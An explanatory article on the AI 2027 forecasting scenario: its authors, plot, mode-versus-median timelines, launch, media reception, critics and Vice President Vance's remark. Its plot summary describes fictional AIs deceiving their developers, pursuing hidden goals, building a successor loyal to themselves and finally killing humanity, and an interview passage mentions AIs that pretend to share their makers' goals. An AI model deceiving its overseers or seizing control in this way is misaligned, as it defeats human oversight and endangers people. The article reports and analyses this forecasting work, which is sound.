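# AI 2027: how the superintelligence scenario reached a mass audience and how its revisions were reported

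## The scenario and what its authors forecast

AI 2027 is a detailed story about the near future of artificial intelligence (AI). In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become far more capable than any human. In one of its two endings, they kill humanity in 2030. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, published the story as a website on 3 April 2025. It reached people who do not normally read forecasts. Podcasts and videos retold it, US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it, and newspapers later reported that its authors had changed their minds. Much of that reporting depended on what the authors had originally predicted, which was less simple than the title suggests.

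Five people signed the document. Daniel Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project. He had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and in 2021 had written an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting program at RAND, an American research institute. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization. Romeo Dean, who specialized in AI chips, was finishing a master's degree at Harvard. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, these four wrote the content. The fifth, the blogger Scott Alexander, volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier style.

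The authors called AI 2027 a scenario, a detailed account of one possible course of events that they don't necessarily think is more likely than not.

### The plot

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* begins in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision and often bungle them. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds the world's largest data centers and focuses on making its models good at AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 has made the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster. China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, starts to pool its researchers and chips around DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model.

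In March 2027 Agent-3 automates coding, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By September a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned. It has acquired goals other than those OpenBrain tried to train into it, and it intends to build a successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's safety researchers collect signs of this in a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to The New York Times in October. A committee of company and government representatives must then choose whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

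In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, and by December 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. During 2028, Agent-5 wins officials' trust and directs the building of a robot economy. In 2029, the United States and China replace their rival systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

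In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. The company goes back to models that reason in readable English, starting with Safer-1, and reaches superintelligence with Safer-4 in April 2028. China's AI is misaligned but weaker, and in July 2028 Safer-4 strikes a deal with it over resources in space. Around 2030, a bloodless coup leads to elections in China, and people begin to settle the solar system. The scenario leaves open whether the committee that controls the AI will ever give up its power.

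### What the authors said about their own certainty

The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control from the same starting point. They recommended neither branch as a plan. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave several reasons for having two endings, including a worry that a single ending would make the team look more confident than it was.

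Lifland also explained that the team tried to put what it thought most likely into the large features of the story, such as the timing, the misalignment and the government's involvement. It then filled in particulars that it knew were each improbable. Lifland recalled, for instance, that the specific goals the AIs acquire had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Choosing the most likely event at every step would also have made the story too calm, because when many strange events each have a small chance of happening, some of them usually will.

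The scenario's timing later caused confusion, which the layout of the page helps explain. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opened by predicting that superhuman AI would have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution, and called the scenario "our best guess about what that might look like". A footnote to that sentence, on a separate linked page, said that the authors disagreed somewhat among themselves and that "our median AGI arrival date is somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.) The footnote added, "This scenario depicts something like our mode."

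A foreword with four headings followed the opening lines. Under "What is this?" the authors said that they had tried to be concrete and quantitative, "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures", and added, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." In footnote 4 they denied wanting to make the scenario come true by describing it. Under "Why is it valuable?" they wrote "We have set ourselves an impossible task" and compared it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. The original foreword therefore gave ample warning that the future was uncertain, but the authors mentioned in a footnote that their medians lay beyond 2027, and moved this into the foreword only in November 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a different foreword for the PDF edition, conceding that "much of this is guesswork" but giving neither a mode nor a median.

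Other warnings appeared within the story, in boxes for readers who wanted more detail. In a box after the chapter on late 2026, the authors explained that their forecast up to that point was much better grounded than the rest. Until then they had mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, but from 2027 AI was speeding up its own development, which made everything harder to predict. They also described the leap that fills 2027, from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses all humans at all tasks. This was "roughly our median guess", they wrote, though it might go up to about five times slower or faster. The words "slower" and "faster" suggest that they meant how long the leap takes, not the year it starts, but a reader who had skipped footnote 1 could easily have thought they meant the year.

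AI 2027 stated its dates most plainly in a box under March 2027. The authors have since rewritten that passage, but an Effective Altruism Forum user posting as Manuel copied the April 2025 wording. In that version, the authors' median forecasts for the first AI able to do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer ranged from 2028 to 2030. Their modes ranged from 2027 to 2028, so not all of them thought 2027 was the most likely year.

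The story in AI 2027 divides at October 2027, where the authors compared their task to guessing the moves of a far stronger chess player. The role-playing exercise they run for officials, researchers and journalists starts in April 2027 of the story for a similar reason. The AI Futures Project explained that this is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

### Mode and median

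The modal year is the single year that a forecaster thinks most likely for an event. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The two can lie years apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose that someone gives AGI the following chances:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
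| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 10% | 50% |
| Later or never | 50% | |

Suppose also that no year after 2029 gets more than 10%. The mode is then 2027, the most likely year at 18%. The median is the end of 2029, when the running total reaches 50%.

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but thinks it probably won't arrive by the end of that year, giving it a 26% chance. Both answers follow from the same probability distribution, which is skewed. AGI could come only a little sooner than 2027, but it could come decades later or never, so the median is later than the most likely year.

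A forecaster with these figures could say "2027" one spring and "the end of 2029" the next winter without changing any of them, but anyone comparing the two statements would see a delay of more than two years.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch-day Astral Codex Ten post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". The example also shows how a story set in the most likely year can be a fast one. In the table, 2027 is the most likely year, but an arrival then is earlier than at least 74% of the possibilities.

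While the team was writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI, slipped from 2027 to 2028. Alexander said the team kept 2027 because it was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and because "it would be annoying to change". Lifland similarly told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

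### The milestones and the April 2025 medians

A median date also has to refer to a specific event, and the authors forecast several. The table lists the milestones in the race ending and the dates when OpenBrain reaches them. The last column gives the AI Futures Project's figures for how much faster algorithms improve at each stage than they would with human researchers alone.

| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the story | Speed-up |
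|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding of AI research as well as the best human coder, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
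| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a research supplement on the same website, defined the superhuman coder more precisely. With 5% of its computing power, an AI company must be able to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and those agents must, on average, finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer.

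The authors later changed some of these milestones. They now forecast the Automated Coder instead of the superhuman coder. It is reached when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. They count the SAR milestone as reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They use Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as the milestone for AGI, meaning AI that equals or beats top human experts in nearly every kind of mental work.

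In April 2025 the numerical work centered on the superhuman coder. Lifland worked with Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the supplement but not the story, and they used two models. The simpler one extended a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The other, called benchmarks and gaps, started from the date when AI would master a set of test problems in AI research, then added time for each difference between those tests and real work. Three forecasters from the firm FutureSearch supplied estimates for the second model. Each party also gave an all-things-considered forecast, which allowed for whatever the models may have missed.

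| Median for the superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-length model | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered (80% range) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

All three final medians are later than the medians the models produced. The ranges are also very wide. Lifland, for example, gave a one-in-ten chance that the superhuman coder would arrive only after 2050. Dan Schwarz described FutureSearch's disagreement with the other two forecasters in a separate post, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*. In the benchmarks-and-gaps estimates, the three differed most on how long it would take to develop AI that can work without unit tests or other outside feedback. At the 2024 pace of progress, FutureSearch estimated 18.3 months, Lifland 6 and Jurkovic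 3.

The AGI forecasts are less well documented. The main source is *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post the AI Futures Project published nine months after the scenario. The group acknowledged there that it had not reported its old medians "very prominently". The post gives April 2025 medians of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 from late 2022 until February 2025, two months before the scenario was published, and it changed mainly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps argument. Lifland started from 2030 for the superhuman coder and added a year.

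The other three authors gave no individual figures of this kind. Alexander wrote only that the rest of the team, Alexander included, had medians "later in the 2020s or early 2030s" for the intelligence explosion. The only other figure for Larsen and Dean is the range of 2028 to 2030 that the authors gave jointly for the superhuman coder. None of these medians falls in 2027.

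## Preparation and launch, 2021 to May 2025

Many people who follow AI had heard of Kokotajlo before AI 2027 came out in April 2025, some from the forecast he wrote in 2021 and others from news reports about his departure from OpenAI. Both helped the scenario get attention.

### The 2021 forecast

On 6 August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next five years of AI. He was working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit, and wrote it for a workshop on stories of this kind. Kokotajlo (2021) described his method as writing a history of 2022, assuming it had happened, writing 2023 on that basis, and continuing year by year. He argued that most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events run forwards.

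He expected the real world to diverge from his account quickly. He added that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should show an equally detailed story of their own from 2021 that had proved more accurate.

Much of Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* held up. He imagined chatbots in 2022 that were fun to talk to but erratic, then a year of enormous excitement in which AI products earned enough to pay back their training costs. He expected the United States and China to use export controls in a fight over computer chips. He thought developers in 2025 would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering, and he predicted useful AI assistants in 2026.

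In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the post with Kokotajlo year by year and judged it "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo was more critical. He had expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories by 2026, and accepted that he had probably been wrong. He had also overestimated how quickly manufacturers would build new chip factories. He had underestimated chatbot use, predicting hundreds of millions of users by 2026 when the true number was in the billions. He felt he had been rather lucky with the timing of events.

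The people who introduced AI 2027 to the public relied heavily on this record. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. For example, Kokotajlo had predicted that the US would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI also beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, three years earlier than he predicted. When Alexander praised Kokotajlo's post again in Patel's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast interview released on launch day, Kokotajlo told him he was overselling it.

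Kokotajlo had meant to continue the 2021 story through superintelligence and beyond. He told Patel that he drafted a chapter on 2027, but AI was starting to automate its own development at that point in the story, and he found the result so uncertain that he deleted it. His success from 2022 to 2026 is therefore good evidence that he could work out where existing AI technology was heading, but much weaker evidence that he could predict an intelligence explosion.

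### Leaving OpenAI and writing the scenario

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post. While he worked there he could say less in public about the future of AI, and the promised sequel did not appear. He resigned in 2024. Alexander told Patel that OpenAI wanted Kokotajlo to sign an agreement not to criticize the company and threatened to take back his stock options if he didn't. He refused, at a possible cost of millions of dollars. The press reported the story, and OpenAI agreed to stop imposing the condition on employees.

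Alexander joined the project partly because Kokotajlo had been willing to lose a fortune to speak freely. Many people who talk about AI own shares in AI companies, so outsiders find it hard to know whom to trust. The story also gave interviewers an easy way to introduce Kokotajlo.

Accounts differ slightly on when the work began. Alexander dated it to the summer of 2024, but Lifland told AXRP that he wrote a first version early that year with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of 2024, and the three spent another nine months on it. Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. When Alexander first saw the scenario, it was still a giant spreadsheet.

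The authors also tried out their ideas in more than a dozen role-playing exercises before publication, with hundreds of people, according to the AI Futures Project. Each exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 players. At the start, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen a copy. The players then decide what the companies and governments do. Most games end with superintelligence, but the route varies. Sometimes the governments leave everything to the leading company, sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part.

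Kokotajlo and Lifland also ran writing sessions, which Kokotajlo described on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*). He said participants spent a few hours writing down how they thought the next couple of decades of AI would go. Several wrote out the advances they expected soon, then a gap of fifteen years, then superintelligence. When they read this back, they could not explain what would take fifteen years, and they shortened their forecasts. The exercise may expose muddled thinking, or people may find it easier to write down breakthroughs than delays, in which case the exercise would make almost anyone's forecast earlier.

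Hundreds of people reviewed the text before publication. The AI Futures Project thanked many of them by name, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic about current AI. By launch day, many of the people likely to comment on the scenario had therefore already seen it.

Alexander started volunteering in October 2024 and rewrote several drafts, including the last. The team wrote in the credits that "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours". Lifland told AXRP that Alexander spent much less time on the project than the other four but probably contributed a great deal to its success. Alexander also had a large readership. The Patel interview was his first podcast appearance. He hoped his "celebrity" would persuade people to listen to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor sitting next to an expert on famine.

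### The website

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion forum LessWrong, designed and built the site. A panel beside the text shows statistics for the AI systems in the story, including the current speed-up in algorithmic progress, and updates as the reader scrolls from month to month. When the story reaches October 2027, the reader chooses between two buttons, one for each ending. The scenario also has an audio version, though Kokotajlo recommended reading it on the site.

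A research tab leads to supplements on computing power, security, timelines, the speed of the takeoff and the goals that AIs might acquire. Lifland told AXRP that the story was only partly based on forecasts made beforehand. The authors worked out most of the computing figures early and used them in the story, and they chose the AIs' goals from a list of hypotheses that became a supplement. They wrote the timelines and takeoff forecasts later. These two supplements mainly explained the reasoning behind dates already in the story, although the takeoff forecast also affected how the authors spaced the milestones.

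Kevin Frazier, the law professor who hosted the Lawfare episode, praised the scenario's graphics and said he had listened to part of it at 1.25 times normal speed while running. On 16 May 2025, UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025), a short blog post sharing news articles about AI, linked to the site and called its design "amazing". Lightcone Infrastructure later claimed about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact, arguing that design and branding had greatly affected its reach. The organization was asking for donations at the time, and nobody can say how a plainer page would have done. Its one piece of evidence was that many other teams had since asked it for similar websites.

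The authors also offered money to people who disagreed with them:

| What a critic could do | What the authors offered |
|---|---|
| Find an error | $100 |
| Change their minds on an important forecast, enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario | At least $250 |
| Write a high-quality alternative scenario | $2,500 |
| Disagree about a forecast | A bet |

Within about a week, Kokotajlo had dozens of reported errors to work through, many of them typos. By the second half of April the AI Futures Project had confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against the team's $100 that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post, judged as of April 2028.

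On those terms the team breaks even if the new scenario has one chance in nine of matching the old one. The team member who wrote up the bets thought even those odds were too optimistic, and joked that Kokotajlo was giving money away. The team also found that most of the other bets on offer depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and it did not want to keep betting on the same question.

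### The title

For a long time, the authors just called AI 2027 "our scenario". Kokotajlo's first choice of title was "What 2027 Looks Like", because he thought of the project as finishing the story he had begun in 2021, and his second was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". After much discussion, he came to agree that the title should be short and contain the number 27. The team then held a survey, in which one member ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. That member later thought that only the third would have been better than "AI 2027". Kokotajlo used "What Superintelligence Looks Like" as an unofficial subtitle when he posted the scenario on LessWrong. Even under that title, the proposed web address would have contained 2027.

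When the title was later criticized for staking the authors' credibility on a single year, a member of the team said that they would probably have changed it if the critic had complained before the launch. Others argued that no alternative would have attracted as much attention. They also said that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have misdescribed the contents, because only about seven paragraphs deal with that subject and almost everything else is about how and when powerful AI arrives.

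The AI Futures Project maintained that AI 2027 was obviously not a confident prediction of AGI in 2027, and that the website had clearly stated this. The statement appeared mostly in a footnote and in a box partway through the story, and many more people saw the title than saw either of those.

### The first two weeks

Kevin Roose, technology columnist at The New York Times, visited Kokotajlo and Lifland at their small office in Berkeley, California, about a week before the launch and had a column ready for launch week. The Star in Malaysia ran it on 4 April as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Roose described Kokotajlo writing the four milestones on a whiteboard and explaining that AI would pass the first in early 2027 "if current trends hold". Asked what life would be like in 2030 if things went badly, Kokotajlo suggested that the sky might be full of pollution and the people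 dead.

In a column for general newspaper readers during the scenario's first week, Roose called it "rigorously researched science fiction". He reported that Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. He also quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research lab in Seattle, who had read the scenario and did not think it had a scientific basis. Roose agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, but doubted that superhuman coders would automatically pick up every other skill. He still thought the exercise was worthwhile.

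Dwarkesh Patel's podcast has a more technical audience and is popular with people who work in AI. His launch-day interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander ran for more than two and a half hours. Patel had started out skeptical and had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion three or four times while preparing. He asked why language models, trained on nearly everything written, had made so few discoveries by connecting facts. Kokotajlo answered that developers had not trained them to do it. Alexander said that company leaders were predicting AGI within a few years, and that the public thought this was crazy because it could see only chatbots. He said the scenario was meant to fill in the steps from chatbots to AGI so that the ending would feel earned.

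On 8 April, Alexander (2025) followed the launch post with *My takeaways from AI 2027*, which gave his thoughts on cyberwarfare, open-source AI and the automation of the physical economy. Members of the team also took questions from his readers in a public session on the blog.

On 11 April, Kokotajlo appeared on Hard Fork, the podcast Roose hosts with the technology journalist Casey Newton. The episode, *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (2025), began with President Trump's new tariffs, which had dominated that week's news. Kokotajlo guessed that a trade war might delay the scenario's events by a few months.

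When the hosts asked him what was very likely to happen in the next couple of years, he said he "wouldn't say very likely" and put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at only 50%. A week earlier, Roose's column had quoted him predicting AI "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". The two statements conflict, because the superhuman coder is the first of the four milestones and the last had to be less likely than the first. The 50% is much closer to the medians that the authors reported elsewhere, but he gave it in the middle of a long conversation, while the bolder prediction appeared in a newspaper under his photograph.

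Four days later, on 15 April, Kokotajlo told Lawfare's audience of lawyers and security specialists that AI 2027 was "just one of many possible futures", though the one that seemed most likely to the authors. In the same interview with Frazier and colleagues, Lifland said that superhuman AI could come within three or five years, or perhaps ten or twenty. Frazier said he liked the scenario format because it required people to spell out the steps, whereas debate about AI risk too often came down to asking them for their probability of doom.

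Other hosts discussed the scenario without its authors. On *Risky Business*, a podcast about decision-making, the forecaster Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova, who both play poker, argued over whether AI could manipulate people. Silver thought good players learn to resist manipulation. Konnikova answered that this is easier at a poker table, where everyone knows the others are trying to deceive them, than in ordinary life, where people also have to cooperate. The YouTube channel AI Explained summarized and criticized the scenario, and another YouTube presenter went through it page by page, withheld his opinion and received 575 comments. The host of *Doom Debates*, a show about the danger of AI catastrophe, thought the authors had not gone far enough. Kokotajlo also appeared on the podcast *Win Win*, and Lifland gave an interview to the campaign group ControlAI.

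### Critics and replies

The authors answered many of their critics in public, which gave the critics' audiences another exchange to follow. On Hard Fork, for example, Roose said that one prominent AI researcher had taken the scenario for an April Fool's joke. Kokotajlo replied, much as he had in 2021, that such people should write a scenario themselves. He predicted that they would either assume AI progress was about to stall or write something just as outlandish.

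The hosts then read an email from David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Autor thought that language models were a very powerful version of one part of human thought, and that improving this part would not supply the others. He wrote that swimming faster and faster does not allow you to fly. Kokotajlo agreed, and pointed out that the AIs in the story go through several fundamental changes of method during 2027. The disagreement then became whether automated coding would bring those changes within months. Kokotajlo repeated the scenario's caution that the process might take five times as long.

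Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, made a different criticism, arguing that publishing the scenario could help bring it about. Kokotajlo told Hard Fork that the team had worried about this from the first day. He gave the example of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had once credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner against building AGI, with speeding up its development by drawing attention to it. Kokotajlo called publication a gamble. He expected many people to react in exactly the wrong way, but he had lost faith in private negotiations and hoped that enough of the public would react well. He offered no evidence that the gamble would work, and could hardly have had any so soon after the launch.

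The host of AI Explained, who goes by Philip, thought that AI 2027 underestimated the gap between scoring well on tests and doing real work. Lifland replied in the comments that the timelines supplement estimated this gap. Philip, who had read it, wrote that it ignored two of his four concerns and assumed away a third. One concern was that specialist companies hold private data that a general model would need to match them, and would have good reason not to share it. He also objected that an 80% success rate, the threshold in one of the forecasts, would be useless for tasks that must almost never fail.

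Philip also expected more public anger about AI hackers than the authors did. They had forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polls. The AI Futures Project stood by that number because few people name any one issue, and climate change had received only 1% the month before.

Steve Newman objected, citing Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. The scenario requires AI research to go as much as 250 times faster. If even 0.4% of the work still went at its old pace, that part alone would take up all the time available, however fast the rest became. Newman expected at least one such bottleneck.

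The team endorsed a reply from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that humans would not be a bottleneck once AI was better than the best human researchers at every part of the job. He thought Newman should have focused on computing power, a serious possible bottleneck because experiments need chips and faster thinking does not produce more of them. Greenblatt left open whether AIs with much better judgment could get a hundred times more out of the same chips.

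Peter Johnson examined the task-length model and found that its result barely depended on how capable AI was at the start, because the model assumed that the trend in task length would keep getting steeper. He complained that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had built in this assumption "in a quick-and-dirty way" and agreed to make its effect clearer. It defended the assumption as realistic for present-day AI, and added that its views had rested more on the other model, called benchmarks and gaps.

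A writer called Yitzi accepted the invitation to write an alternative scenario, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. On their blog, several weeks after the first headlines, the authors used it to explain why their median forecasts were later than the year they considered most likely. Suppose that each of three such shocks has a 30% chance of happening. None is likely enough to belong in a story made up of the most likely events. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which leaves a 66% chance that at least one happens and causes a delay.

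Some readers accepted the forecast and wanted to know what to do about it. In the question session on Astral Codex Ten, one reported that most people they knew who took AI 2027 seriously had responded with "hopeless, inert despair". The team replied that one of its next projects would be a set of recommendations for governments and AI companies.

### Visitors and a wider public

The AI Futures Project gave its first audience figures in the second half of April. Almost a million people had visited the website, and 166,000 had watched the Patel interview. By then team members had also given talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. The website figure is remarkably high for a long forecast with technical appendices, but it doesn't measure how many visitors read to the end, or even as far as the choice between the two endings. The interview figure probably leaves out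 people who listened to it as an audio podcast.

Most of the early venues served people who already followed technology or forecasting. Glenn Beck's program, which has a large conservative audience, was an exception. Blaze Media's *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025), published on 24 April, summarized Beck's interview with Kokotajlo. Beck remarked that superintelligence sounded like a movie everyone had seen. Kokotajlo replied that the people building it had seen those movies too, and that some of the companies had been founded partly out of fear that it could go badly. He said he had left OpenAI because he had heard that controlling AI smarter than people would be a major focus, but saw almost no work on it. The article relayed a former insider's warning about reckless companies but did not name AI 2027 or give any of its dates, so someone who had read only the article would not have known that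 a scenario existed.

Kokotajlo's interview on the *Next Big Idea* podcast followed on 1 May. On 15 May, The New York Times published a long conversation between him and its conservative columnist Ross Douthat, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

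## Vice President Vance's remark, May 2025

Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo was also an episode of his New York Times podcast, *Interesting Times*. The podcast's next guest was Vice President JD Vance, who mentioned in passing that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Journalists were still repeating the remark more than a year later.

### Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo

The line below the headline about total AI domination said that losing your job might be the best case. The conversation's other title, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), echoed the way Douthat greeted his guest. Douthat told listeners that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. Kokotajlo soon added a disclaimer that this was one particular scenario, that events could go faster or slower, and that his current guess was 2028. Douthat joked about the extra year of human civilization,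 but the headline still gave 2027 as the forecast.

Much of the first half was about jobs. Kokotajlo expected AI to take over programming first and most other work soon afterwards, including plumbing, once superintelligent AIs had designed the robots. Douthat doubted it would happen that fast, because factories need land and supply chains, and people would still control both. He guessed that five to ten years would pass between the design of a robot plumber and mass production. Kokotajlo thought it would go much faster, because the AIs would tell a president who was thinking about China that they could transform the economy in one year without regulations or in ten years with them.

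Douthat called this arms race crucial to how the scenario plays out, and asked what each side would fear. Kokotajlo imagined one country using its superintelligence in its army and factories while the other did not deploy its own. After a year or so, the first country would dominate completely, and might be able to shoot down the other's nuclear missiles. He added that AI 2027 "is a forecast, but it's not a recommendation", and that such a race would be quite bad for humanity.

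Douthat and Kokotajlo went on to discuss AIs that pretend to share their makers' goals, the scenario's two endings, and whether such systems would be conscious. Kokotajlo also worried about AI that obeyed its owners, because whoever commanded it could rule without anyone else's cooperation. Douthat observed that governments rarely regulate a danger before it has done serious harm. Kokotajlo agreed, and said that waiting that long to regulate AI would be too late.

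### What Vance said

Vance recorded his interview at the US embassy in Rome, the same day he had spoken to the new pope, Leo XIV. When RealClearReligion (2025) listed the episode on 21 May, the description mentioned deportations, tariffs and Vance's faith, but not AI. In the chapter list for *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*, the part on Vance's worries about AI comes late, starting after 54 minutes and lasting less than five.

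The fullest record of the exchange is a machine transcript, Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. Douthat began with the pope, who had chosen his name in memory of Leo XIII, the pope who worked out a Catholic response to the industrial era. He asked Vance how likely an AI-driven economic revolution was during the administration's time in office. He then mentioned that his last guest (Kokotajlo) had been prophesying imminent doom, and asked how much Vance worried about AI's downsides, "not even on the apocalyptic scale, but on the cultural scale".

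Vance was optimistic about jobs. He said that people in the 1970s had expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, but that there are now more tellers than when the machines were invented. He suggested that truck drivers might get more sleep and spend more time on local deliveries. Douthat pointed out that Vance was predicting fairly slow change compared with other forecasts, and Vance agreed.

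His main worries lay outside the economy. He said young people were dating less, and that millions of teenagers might form attachments to chatbots designed to keep them hooked and then find ordinary people disappointing. He also said people could wake up "very soon" in a world without cybersecurity, where bank accounts were no longer safe and AI was disrupting communications in space. He said he was worried about this stuff and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," though he hadn't listened to the podcast. Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist, and moved on to his last question about AI.

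That question was whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, given the arms race. Vance answered that he didn't know. If the United States paused and the People's Republic of China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He then returned to the pope, saying that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership through the changes AI would bring, but the Church was. He said he prayed that Leo would recognize the opportunity.

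### What the remark establishes

Vance was almost certainly talking about AI 2027, though he named neither the scenario nor its author. Douthat had just reminded him of the prophecies of the previous guest, who had come on the show to discuss the scenario.

Nobody asked Vance how much of *AI 2027* he had read. The website contains two endings, dozens of notes and five research supplements, and an official could honestly claim to have read "the paper" after finishing only the main story. A year later, he was more specific about *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, telling NBC News that he had read "bits and pieces" of it and some coverage of it (America Magazine, 2026).

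He didn't say he agreed with the scenario either. The "stuff" that worried him most naturally refers to the chatbots and failing cybersecurity he had just listed. AI hackers appear in AI 2027, but a vice president could hear about them from many other sources. He didn't mention AI automating AI research or acquiring goals of its own. His expectations for truck drivers are also hard to reconcile with a story in which AI surpasses humans at nearly everything within three years. His silence on human extinction is weaker evidence, because Douthat had asked him to leave the apocalypse out.

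### How others restated it

Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, an early newsletter article on the interview, did not mention the paper. It credited Vance for engaging with AI at all but criticized his answer on jobs, pointing out that the number of bank tellers had peaked in 2007 and had since fallen by about half.

The Guardian mentioned the remark in January 2026, when it reported on the authors' longer forecasts. According to the Irish Examiner's reprint, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Vance "appeared to reference AI 2027" while discussing the arms race with China. "Appeared" was fair, since Vance had not given the paper's title. But the context was slightly wrong, because Vance mentioned the paper after talking about cybersecurity, and Douthat brought up the arms race in the next question.

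The same month, Inc. wrote that Vance had "reportedly read" the scenario. This makes the claim sound like hearsay, though Vance had made it himself on a recorded podcast. In July 2026, Axios' *First look*, a story about the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, said without qualification that AI 2027 "was read by Vice President JD Vance". This is probably true, but the evidence is still one sentence from Vance.

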